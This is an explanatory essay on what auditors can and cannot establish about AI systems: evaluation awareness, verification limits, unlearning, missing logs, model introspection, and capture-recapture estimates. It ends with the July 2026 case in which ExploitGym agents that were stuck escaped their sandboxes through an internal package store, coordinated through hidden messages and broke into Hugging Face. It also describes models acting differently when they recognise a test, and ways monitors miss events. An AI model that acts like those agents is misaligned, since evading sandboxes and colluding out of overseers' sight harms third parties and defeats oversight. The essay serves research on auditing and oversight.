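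These results seem to conflict with a finding by Knecht and colleagues, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Both could be true, because an explicit statement from the user may affect a model more than a passing remark in its own reasoning. According to the same summary, Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

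Researchers can also suppress the activations associated with evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in that model, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic offers two explanations, which the experiment does not distinguish. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or its suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be suspicious in real life too.

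Testers of the newest models have had to discount some of their own results. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models do. The news site Transformer reports the same of GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour by Astra "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added to its account of the limitations that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

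If an auditor can only run tests that the model can recognise as tests, the model's behaviour outside them may be a structural gap. Records of ordinary use, or permission to alter the model's activations, could narrow that gap. More realistic tests might also help, but perhaps not for long. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that even a scenario built from real conversations is a test.

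### Every possible input

Before deploying an agent, a company might want a guarantee that the agent will never send a confidential file to an outsider, whatever anyone writes to it. People often cite Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem against such guarantees. It is about properties that depend on what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

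Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever send the file. We could add a final line that sends the file to any program that otherwise sends nothing. The new program would send the file exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

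In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that companies cannot reliably govern agents by examining their behaviour. He proposes a design in which an agent's code can only request actions, and a single checkpoint grants or refuses each request. The checkpoint only has to determine whether the request has the right permission, which a computer can always decide without working out what the whole program will do.

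McCann is right that nobody can build a checker that works for every possible agent program. But the theorem does not rule out checking a particular one. For example, a program with no way to reach the network can't send the file over it. The theorem also allows a monitor that inspects each action as it comes up, and such a monitor can stop an agent as it tries to send a file without having predicted the attempt. McCann would not call this a monitor, because it can block actions, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

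McCann's main argument against monitors that only watch does not involve Rice's theorem. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and the agent takes 100 independent actions, there is a 63% chance that the monitor misses at least one. The arithmetic is correct, but these gaps are contingent if a permitted instrument could cover the remaining 1%. McCann's checkpoint does not remove the need for judgement. An agent with permission to send e-mail could still put a secret in a message, and McCann acknowledges that his system would faithfully carry out a bad policy.

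McCann also concedes that questions about agents with bounded behaviour are decidable in principle, though often too hard in practice. A language model with a limited context window is an example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. With unlimited time, an auditor could simply try them all. A computer that tested a billion billion prompts every second for 10 billion years would get through about 3 × 10^35 of them, and a computer a million times faster would add only six to the exponent. An agent that saves notes to files has more memory than its context window, but the memory of any real computer is still finite.

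Testing a random sample of prompts takes much less computation than testing them all. If n random prompts produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is no higher than the value for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n. A million successful tests therefore give an upper limit of about 3 failures per million prompts. A service that receives 10 million similar prompts a day could still have about 30 failures a day. The estimate does not protect against an attacker, who can search for the rare prompt that works. In theory, someone could hide a behaviour so that finding the prompt that triggers it would require solving a cryptographic problem that experts believe no feasible computation can solve.

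An auditor can sometimes cover all 10^5,000 prompts at once by proving something about the rest of the system. If the harness gives the agent no tool that could send anything outside the company, the auditor doesn't need to know what the model would write for each prompt. McCann's proposal is most persuasive in cases like this. But restricting the agent this way makes it less useful, and the proof covers only the routes that the auditor has thought to include.

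### Conditions that nobody has observed

A system can also meet conditions that are new to everyone. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict a system's decisions from its past behaviour alone. They assume that the system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. They also assume that it is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the conditions where the observer watched it. The observer knows every decision and its outcome but cannot look inside the system.

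In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure affects how well the treatments work, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of those patients do well on A, but only half do well on B. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose?

The observer's knowledge is compatible with a wide range of outcomes, even though A seems the obvious answer. Previously, 60% of patients would have had poor blood pressure. Nobody has seen how these patients respond to either treatment when a drug corrects their blood pressure, and they may differ from the others in ways the observer can't see, such as fitness.

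| Treatment | Patients known to do well | If none of the other 60% do well | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The system may therefore expect A to be better by as much as 80 percentage points, or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range cannot be narrower without further information, because for each extreme, some internal model fits everything the observer has seen. Two systems with identical records could make opposite choices for the new patients, and watching them treat a million more patients under the old conditions would not reveal the difference.

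In other cases, the past is enough. Let p be the share of patients who already had good blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of A and B among them. With no other information about the patient, an observer can be sure that the system will prefer A if

p(a − b) > 1 − p.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out B. If 80% of patients had had good blood pressure, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2, and the observer could rule out B. Past observations are therefore more useful when the new conditions are more familiar.

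Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's predicted probabilities may be a distance of up to 0.1 from the true ones, A could be worse by about 55 points instead of 40. If the system uses its own measure of health, which agrees with the hospital's for at least 90% of the patients who do well, the figure is 64 points. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range again, as does knowing how the variables affect one another.

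Even under familiar conditions, some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour. By one definition, a system intends to be fair if it expects that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Suppose members of one group do well 70% of the time. Bellot and colleagues show that the system could expect their success rate to have been anywhere from 70 points lower to 30 points higher had they belonged to the other group. This range always includes zero and is always 100 points wide, so an observer who has only behaviour can never conclude that the system intends to be unfair, or that it is even close to fair. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a similar reason, someone who passively monitors an agent's messages may be unable to tell whether they leak private information without knowing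 which private record lay behind each message.

These theorems assume an idealised decision-maker, and deployed language models may not choose as consistently. They also apply only to an observer who must rely on past behaviour. If testers can run the system on the new patients, or on a good simulation of them, they can see which treatment it chooses and close the gap, at least for the conditions they think to test.

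### Which examples went into the weights

Suppose a developer denies training a model on someone's private letters, and an auditor who has the final weights wants to check. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi and colleagues explain why the weights may not be enough. They study unlearning, the attempt to remove an example's influence from a trained model.

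Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, works out how the weights should change to fit each one better, and applies the average change. Imagine a model with a single weight w that tries to match the numbers it is given. A step might be

new w = w + 0.5 × (average of the batch − w).

If the weight w starts at 0, a batch containing 2 and 4 moves it to 1.5, and so does a batch containing 3 and 3. An auditor who knows only that the weight is 1.5 cannot tell whether the developer used the number 4. Thudi and colleagues use the term "forging example" for a substitute that has the same effect. In a real model, an exact substitute is harder to find, and the match may be only approximate.

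Because forging is possible, an auditor has no general way to prove from the weights that the developer did not use an example. The weights can still contain evidence, however. If a model recites a long private letter word for word, the developer almost certainly trained it on the letter or a copy. An auditor learns much less from a model's failure to recite the letter.

A training log that lists the examples in each batch would distinguish 2 and 4 from 3 and 3. But a dishonest developer could train on 2 and 4 and write 3 and 3 in the log. An auditor who repeated the step from the log would get 1.5 and find nothing wrong. Because a false log can reproduce the weights, the auditor needs other evidence that the log is accurate, such as an independent record from the computers that did the training.

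Thudi and colleagues suggest that researchers redefine unlearning, for instance by restricting the training process so that forging examples are harder to find. An outsider might choose each batch's examples at random, which would give the developer less freedom to pick a convenient substitute. With a trustworthy log or a restricted process, an auditor can check a claim about training data that they could not settle from the weights alone.

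### Four sorts of limit

The limits in these examples have different causes. A limit is logical if no technology could remove it, because the question rules out the observation or algorithm that would answer it. It is physical if the answer depended on a state of the world that no longer exists and nobody can recreate. It is computational if the observer has enough information to determine the answer but cannot work it out in any reasonable time. It is access-based if it depends on what the observer may examine or try.

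| Question | Main limit | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| What would this run have done with a different input? | Logical | Rerunning the saved model, if one assumes it would have behaved the same way then |
| How would the outside world have responded? | Physical | Snapshots and simulations |
| How does a system behave with no observation at all? | Logical | Inference from silently monitored runs |
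| Does an arbitrary program ever break a rule? | Logical, for a checker that must work on every program | Limiting what programs can do |
| Does this model break a rule on any prompt? | Computational | Random tests, or a proof about its tools |
| What will it do in new conditions, judging from old behaviour? | Access-based | Tests in the new conditions |
| Did the developer train on this example, judging from the weights? | Access-based | A trustworthy training log |

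Under the formal test, a gap is structural if two possibilities leave the same record but have different answers. This test is awkward to apply when the obstacle is computation. Two models with the same weights and software break a rule on exactly the same prompts, so an auditor with the weights has all the information needed to identify those prompts. The gap is structural only if the permitted methods exclude calculations that would take longer than the age of the universe, as any realistic list of methods does.

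An access-based limit can also become a physical one if, for example, the developer deletes every copy of a training log before a court or contract gives an auditor access.

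## Why an observer inside the system may not be able to tell the two apart

To classify a gap, someone has to know which instruments could have captured the missing fact. An inside observer (a person, program or model whose only evidence is what the system stores or passes on) often doesn't know this. An auditor who works only from exported logs is an inside observer, and so is an agent when a user asks it what it did last week.

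### Two companies with the same records

Suppose two companies use the same agent, and at each company the agent runs a script that may contact an outside server. Both companies' records contain the command and the word "done". Company A has a network monitor that would have recorded any connection, but somebody had switched it off. At Company B, the script runs on a supplier's computers, which no permitted instrument can reach, and the supplier always returns "done" after the same delay.

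| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Could a connection have affected a permitted instrument? | Yes, if the monitor had been on | No |
| Records | command, "done" | command, "done" |
| Kind of gap | Contingent | Structural |

An inside observer who has these records but doesn't know which company they came from cannot classify the gap. The observer can judge only from the evidence, which is the same at both companies, and so reaches the same verdict about both. The correct verdicts differ, so the observer is wrong about one of them. Giving no verdict avoids the error but leaves the gap unclassified.

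More records of the same kind don't help. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds that the records came from A rather than B are

odds afterwards = odds before × P(records | A) / P(records | B).

If the records are equally probable at both companies, the fraction is 1. An observer who starts out thinking that A is three times as likely as B will still think so after a million runs.

Information about the instruments can help an observer tell the two apart. If Company A's records include a settings file that lists the monitor and what it can capture, the two sets of records differ and the argument does not apply. Someone at the company could also turn the monitor on and run the script again. Bollig notes that a monitor works while the program runs, but people usually establish whether a suitable monitor can exist by analysing a model of the system beforehand. If the system is a black box in Bollig's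 sense, the observer has no reliable model to analyse.

### Models that fit the same logs

Statisticians who work with incomplete data face a similar problem, because they often don't know why values are missing. Rubin distinguished three mechanisms in 1976, which can be applied to logs as follows:

- Logs are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one has nothing to do with what happened in the run. A company that logs a random sample of its runs is an example.
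- Logs are missing at random if the chance depends only on facts that somebody did record, such as the time at which each run started.
- Logs are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing information itself, even after allowing for the recorded facts. This happens if agents that break a rule also tend to crash the logger.

An analyst can correct for the second mechanism. Suppose a company has logs for 600 of its 1,000 runs, and half of the 1,000 runs were by day and half by night. The 400 day logs contain 2 violations of a rule and the 200 night logs contain 4. If only the time of day affects which logs are missing, the analyst can estimate 2.5 violations among all the day runs and 10 among all the night runs, or 12.5 in total. Ignoring the time of day would give a total of 10.

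Now suppose that nobody kept the start times, so the analyst knows only that 1,000 runs left 600 logs with 6 violations. Here are two explanations that fit these figures exactly:

| | 10 violations in total | 100 violations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Violating runs with a log | 60% of 10 = 6 | 6% of 100 = 6 |
| Clean runs with a log | 60% of 990 = 594 | 66% of 900 = 594 |
| Violations among the 400 unlogged runs | 4 | 94 |

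In both cases, a run has a 0.6% chance of leaving a log with a violation, a 59.4% chance of leaving a clean log and a 40% chance of leaving no log. A million runs would produce about 600,000 logs, 6,000 of them with a violation, under either explanation, so the analyst could not tell which explanation is right by collecting more logs the same way.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that this is always possible. For any model in which the missing values affect what is missing, there is another that fits the observed data equally well and in which they do not. The proof splits a model into three factors:

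f(r) · f(y_obs | r) · f(y_mis | y_obs, r).

Here r is the pattern of missing values, y_obs the observed values and y_mis the missing ones. The first factor is the probability of each pattern, and the second describes the observed values within each pattern. Only the third describes the missing values, so the data do not constrain it. An analyst can therefore replace it with a version in which missing values behave like observed ones, without changing the fit. In the example, 1% of the logged runs contain a violation. Applying that rate to the 400 unlogged runs gives 4 violations instead of 94, which turns the right-hand column into the left-hand one.

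Molenberghs and colleagues point out that a test for whether data are missing not at random depends on an assumed form for the alternative, and the observed data can confirm that form only for the observed values.

The theorem is about why values are missing, which is not quite the same as whether a gap is structural or contingent. An event that a logger can never capture is the extreme case, where the chance of leaving a log is 0%. The 100 violations might consist of 10 that the logger had a 60% chance of capturing and 90 that it could never capture. This fits the 600 logs just as well as a 6% chance for every violation. The analyst therefore can't tell a logger that could capture any violation but usually doesn't from one that can never capture most of them.

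The analyst can give a range for the true rate without assuming anything about the missing logs. The rate is 0.6% (6 in 1,000) if none of the 400 unlogged runs broke the rule, and 40.6% (406 in 1,000) if all of them did. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the logs are missing, and adding more runs would not narrow it if the same share went unlogged.

A modest assumption can narrow the range a great deal. If violating runs were at least half as likely to leave a log as clean ones, there were at most 19 violations, or 1.9%. But the analyst needs a reason from outside the 600 logs to believe this assumption. Even the wide range is correct only if every log without a violation comes from a clean run. If the logger can miss violations in the runs it logs, the upper limit rises to 100%.

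### Crashed or merely slow

Suppose an agent delegates a job to a second agent and has heard nothing after an hour. The second agent may have crashed, or it may still be working.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, study programs that cooperate by exchanging messages. They assume that a program can run at any speed, that a message can take any length of time, that the programs have no synchronised clocks, and that no program can detect when another has stopped. They note that a waiting program then cannot tell whether another program has stopped or is just very slow. This follows directly from the assumptions. Their theorem is a stronger result about consensus, which means getting all the working programs to agree on a value. It shows that any method for reaching consensus under these conditions might never finish if even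 one program can fail.

The waiting agent is in much the same position as the observer of the two companies. Suppose the second agent either crashes at 14:00 or sends an answer at 14:00 that takes two hours to arrive. At 15:00 the waiting agent has the same record in either case. If every answer were guaranteed to arrive within ten seconds, the waiting agent could conclude after eleven seconds of silence that something had failed. According to the abstract of the consensus paper, solutions exist for synchronous systems, where programs can rely on such limits. Many programs give up after a fixed time, which is a guess unless someone has guaranteed the limit.

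A lack of log entries raises the same problem. One entry proves that events of that kind can reach the log, but years without one don't prove that they can't. Waiting makes more sense for a message than for a log entry, though, because a slow message may still arrive, while a monitor that is off will record nothing until somebody turns it on.

### What the theorems about self-measurement prove

Several theorems limit what an observer can learn about a machine by experiment, or about a system the observer belongs to. They do not prove that an AI system can never know its own state.

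In 1956, Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, describe his example, a four-state machine that always displays a 0 or a 1.

| State | Display | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

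If the machine displays 0, it is in state 1, 2 or 3. Entering 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, so no later output can show which of the two the machine started in. Entering 1 sends both state 1 and state 2 to state 3. For any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment identifies the starting state in every case, because either first input makes two of the possible starting states impossible to tell apart afterwards.

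This limit applies to someone who can only send messages to a running agent. Each question becomes part of the agent's context, and the observer can't go back and ask a different one first. But Calude and Calude note that anyone who opens the machine can see its state, and an auditor with the right access can inspect software in the same way. Software is also easy to copy. An auditor with two copies of Moore's machine in the same state could enter 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the two displays together would identify the state.

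Moore's second theorem is closer to the problem of the two companies. For any finite set of experiments on a machine, other machines would have given the same results, although a further experiment could tell them apart. This is because the observed behaviour might be only part of what a larger machine can do. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) concludes that finite observations can establish that a system has certain degrees of freedom, roughly the independent ways it can vary, but never that it has no others.

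This argument applies to AI systems with little change. An auditor can learn from logs that an event can leave a trace by some route, but not that there is no other route. The argument depends on larger machines being possible, so it does not limit an auditor who has a complete and reliable design of the system.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For non-quantum systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. Suppose a computer has three bits of memory, two of which belong to a monitoring program. The computer has eight possible states and the monitor has only four, so at least two states of the computer leave the monitor in the same state.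 Giving the monitor another bit doesn't help, because the computer then has sixteen states and the monitor has only eight. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) proves a related result and concludes that adding capabilities to the observing component does not remove the limit.

Breuer's theorem applies to any agent or monitor that is part of the computer it observes. But it proves only that the monitor cannot tell some states apart, and those may not be the states an investigator cares about. For example, a monitor needs only one bit to represent whether the network log is on. An auditor outside the computer is not subject to this limit when observing that computer.

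Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls observation perfect if the observer gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. He argues that an observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it cannot perfectly observe itself. A simple case of the same kind is a device that has to use its display to answer the question "Will this display read 'no'?" Whichever answer it displays will be false, although a bystander can answer correctly by looking at the display.

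Most questions about a past run do not refer to themselves like this. An agent could answer "Was the network log on at 14:00?", for example, if somebody had given it the information. A more practical concern is that a monitor can fail together with whatever it monitors, as happened with OpenAI's audit log, but no theorem makes such joint failures unavoidable.

### What an agent can say about its own past

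Suppose an agent reads three digits and has to report the largest. It keeps only the largest digit so far, which is all it needs, and ends up with a 9. If someone later asks which digits it read, the agent cannot work out the answer, because 271 of the 1,000 possible sequences, including 394 and 912, have 9 as their largest digit.

In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measure how much an agent has to retain. They group histories that require the same answers for any task the agent might still have to do. If there are N groups, the agent needs at least log₂ N bits. For a three-digit sequence, reporting the largest digit requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but repeating the whole sequence requires log₂ 1,000, or about 10. An agent can therefore remember everything its task requires and still be unable to report how it did the task.

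In one experiment, four models alternately stored and recalled labelled values. They could be asked for any of eight values, but the harness gave them only the latest four. When the required value was missing, the models answered correctly 11.3% of the time, and restoring it raised accuracy to 100%. To check that the extra text itself was not the cause, the researchers also added an irrelevant value of the same length, and accuracy was 0%. In a related task, accuracy fell from 99.7% with 16 values available to 9.2% with two, although the models still answered almost perfectly about the values they had.

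An error can also carry over into later steps. In one 64-step run, the agent made 19 errors at steps where an input was missing and 26 more because it reused earlier wrong results. It made no calculation errors of its own. At those 26 steps, the agent followed its instructions correctly but used a wrong number, so checking its arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

The agent may not be able to tell why its memory is incomplete. In another test, the memory had room for all 16 results that the agent might need. A common policy, which discards whatever the agent has gone longest without using, threw away some of them, and accuracy was 41.0%. When the harness kept all 16, accuracy was 93.4%. The system could have kept the missing results, so the gap was contingent, but an agent that finds only an incomplete memory could equally be in a system with no room for them.

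An agent may also fail to find a fact that is still available. In 88 trials, Mehrotra and colleagues let models rebuild a missing result by choosing which earlier results to read, while the harness did the arithmetic. The models succeeded in 69 trials and stopped too early in the other 19. An agent's failure to recover a fact is therefore weak evidence that nobody can.

### Whether a model can report its internal states

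An investigator could also ask a model what was going on inside it. A language model will usually answer fluently, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it may have made the answer up. To test whether such answers depend on the model's internal state, researchers use concept injection. They add a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they planted the pattern, they know the right answer. The paper concludes that models can sometimes answer questions about their internal states accurately.

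A correct answer is not enough to show introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four criteria from Lindsey. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state, so that changing the state would change the report. The influence must stay inside the model, which excludes cases where the model reads its own strange output and infers that something is wrong. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

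To meet the third criterion, the study changes the model's activations while keeping the visible text the same. It compares runs with and without an injection and varies where the injection occurs. If the model's reports follow these changes, the text can't be the reason. The study finds support for a process in which the model, before it answers, handles information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it.

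*Latent Introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can tell that somebody injected a concept earlier. For the open model Qwen-32B, the answers and later activations contained information about whether there had been an injection and which concept it was, though only with some prompts. One rival explanation is that an injection just makes words related to the concept more likely. This could explain why such words appear in free text during an injection, but not the concept-specific information that the researchers measured. The researchers claim only that the injected pattern persists and that later processing reads it. They say it would take further experiments to distinguish this from a separate ability of the model to monitor itself.

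*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews objections from other researchers. Morris and Plunkett warn of "causal bypassing", where an injection produces a correct report without passing through the internal state in question. Lederman and Mahowald examined whether models notice an injection only because it makes the text they are reading seem unusual. They also found that models can often detect that something is wrong but then make up which concept was injected. An investigator should therefore probably give more weight to a model's report that something was unusual than to its account of what it was.

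Training can make the reports much better. According to the same review, Rivera and Africa trained models that could detect injections of concepts absent from the training data with up to 95.5% accuracy, and name the concept in 71.2% of cases. They observed no false alarms. A "yes" from such a model would be good evidence of an injection of the kind tested, but a "no" would be weaker evidence that there was none, because the model can miss one. The tests also used patterns that researchers had planted, and a model that can detect an injected pattern for bread may not be able to report a motive that arose during its ordinary work.

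Asking the model weeks later raises a further problem, because it usually has to recompute its activations from the transcript. If someone had altered the original activations without changing the text, the recomputed ones would not include the alteration, so even a perfectly introspective model could not report it.

### Knowing what the loggers should have recorded

The logging specification, which sets out what each logger captures and when it runs, may seem to give an observer a way around the argument. Suppose it lists a monitor that captures every outgoing connection but is off for maintenance from 14:00 to 15:00, and the agent ran its script at 14:20. If the specification is right, the gap is contingent.

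This is a good objection, because a specification is the kind of information about instruments that can distinguish the two companies. But it describes how the system should work, and the observer still has to establish that it did. "Every outgoing connection" might mean only those from one computer, which would exclude a script on a supplier's machines. The document might also be out of date.

The loggers may also have failed to follow the specification. While OpenAI's audit log was failing, a customer who trusted the specification could have taken a missing entry to mean that nobody had created an API key. That would have been a worse mistake than failing to classify the gap, because the customer would not have realised there was a gap.

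For an observer inside the system, the specification is one more file that the system passes on. A company with an accurate specification and a company with an inaccurate one can have identical files, so the observer cannot tell from the files alone whether the specification is accurate. A second document that certifies the first has the same weakness. Eventually the observer has to trust something, or someone has to inspect the system from outside. It may be reasonable to trust a specification that past inspections have confirmed, but the observer's confidence then comes from those inspections.

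Leaving out detail can cause a different error. Bollig points out that a model that hides or simplifies parts of a system may include runs that the real system could never produce. A structural verdict may therefore be wrong if one of the indistinguishable runs behind it is possible only in the model.

An engineer can check more directly by making the script contact a test server, confirming on that server that the connection arrived, and then looking for it in the log. The confirmation has to come from outside the system because an agent working alone might have only a tool's reply as evidence that the connection took place. A missing log entry could then mean that the tool never connected.

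If the planted connection appears in the log, the monitor can record connections of that kind. A gap that arose while the same monitor was off is then contingent if the missing connection was of that kind. One success doesn't establish that the monitor is reliable. If it records all of 300 planted connections, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of similar ones, by the same calculation as for random prompts. An attacker's connection may not be similar, since the attacker may have chosen a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

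If the planted connection does not appear, the monitor may be off or broken, a filter may exclude test servers, or there may be no route from the connection to the monitor. The engineer can check that the monitor is on, repair it, remove the filter and try again. But even a hundred failures would show only that this monitor did not capture these connections, while calling the gap structural means claiming that no permitted instrument could capture them.

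The test also applies only to the system as it is on the day the test is run. If the company replaced its monitor in June, a connection planted in October is weak evidence about a run in March, unless someone can reinstall the old monitor with its old settings and repeat the test.

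## How investigators estimate what is missing: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Investigators almost never have a complete list of events to compare their records with. They can still estimate how much the records leave out if they have two overlapping lists, events they planted themselves, or a random sample of runs. In August 2026, three outside researchers had to make such estimates about agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test at OpenAI.

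### Three ways to count what nobody recorded

Suppose two monitors watch the same agents for a month. One finds 60 incidents and the other finds 40, and 24 incidents are on both lists. The first monitor therefore found 24 of the second monitor's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the incidents there were, its own 60 are 60% of the total, and the total is

60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

Between them, the monitors found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so both missed about 24 others. Biologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate an animal population from the number of marked animals in a second catch. With counts this small, chance alone could easily move the estimate by 10 in either direction.

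The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often false, because some incidents are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 noisy and 50 quiet, and each monitor catches 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Each monitor finds about 50 incidents, and about 41 are on both lists, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 incidents instead of 100. The estimate is too low because almost all the shared incidents are noisy, which makes each monitor seem to catch a larger share of all incidents than it does. If the two monitors specialise in different kinds of incident, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high.

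Investigators can estimate a monitor's detection rate directly by planting test events. If an engineer plants 50 events and the monitor records 40, it catches about 80% of events like these. If it also recorded 120 real events, there were probably about 120 / 0.8 = 150 in total. With only 50 planted events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%, which puts the total between about 130 and 180. Even this range is wrong if the real events were harder to catch than the planted ones.

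An auditor who finds no incidents in a random sample of runs can still set an upper limit on how common they are. If the auditor finds none in 3,000 runs, the limit is about 3/3,000, or 0.1% of runs, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the auditor would recognise every incident in the sample. If the auditor would recognise only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%, and if only one in ten, it rises to 1%.

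All three methods fail for events that no monitor could catch. Suppose that, besides the 100 incidents above, there were 500 more that left no trace in anything the two monitors can read. The monitors would still find 60 and 40 incidents with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. The planted-event method divides the number of recorded events by the detection rate, but both are zero for these incidents, so the division has no answer. The auditor's limit grows as the chance of recognising an incident shrinks, until it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

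The records would be the same with or without the 500 extra incidents, so no calculation from them can reveal those incidents. An estimate that monitors missed only a few events is therefore evidence about a contingent gap, but it doesn't show how large a structural gap might be. To estimate a structural gap, the investigator can only use a worst-case range, like the one for the 400 unlogged runs, or argue from the system's design.

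### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular vulnerability. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed environments without direct access to the internet, but they could all install software from an internal store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory and reach the internet through it.

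Between July 11 and 13, agents used login credentials found online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get into part of the company's production infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories, among other things. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

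Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Three days later, OpenAI began to investigate an alert about its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. It also shows how a second set of records can help, since OpenAI's alert did not indicate a connection with Hugging Face, and the companies found one by comparing their records.

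### The data OpenAI handed over

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They could ask OpenAI for data, and it supplied more several times, but they could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

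One of the investigators' two main sources was a copy, made by OpenAI on July 20, of the part of Artifactory that the agents had used as their main message board. It contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents had begun their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of a reverse alphabetical list, and this also made them easy for the investigators to find. About 1.2 million entries began this way. Most were pieces of some 6,000 files that agents had split up, and about 63,000 were separate messages. With the help of an OpenAI researcher, the investigators also examined the other 18.8 million entries and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

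The other source was a set of transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. OpenAI provided about 285 on the first visit, starting with about 80 and then adding the rest. It had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts picked this way are useful for learning how the attack worked, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part or what else the agents were doing, because an agent busy with something else is unlikely to be among them.

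On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts. This time it had found them with a simple search of ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 for the message board's name. Some were already in the first set, so the team then had about 1,300.

### Tracing 100 messages

During the second visit, the team tried to measure how much of the incident the 285 transcripts contained. It drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the writer of each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. It estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

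This is the first half of a capture-recapture calculation. The board is one list of what agents did and the transcripts are another, and the share of the board's list that also appears in the transcripts is an estimate of how complete the transcripts are. The difference between three and six means that the first search missed at least half of the writers it could have found, so a failure to trace a message was weak evidence that its writer was absent.

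On the third visit, the team drew another 100 messages from July 7 to 13. It told its AI agent to search the larger set exhaustively and to try other methods if the first attempt failed.

| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| The agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Neither | 1 |

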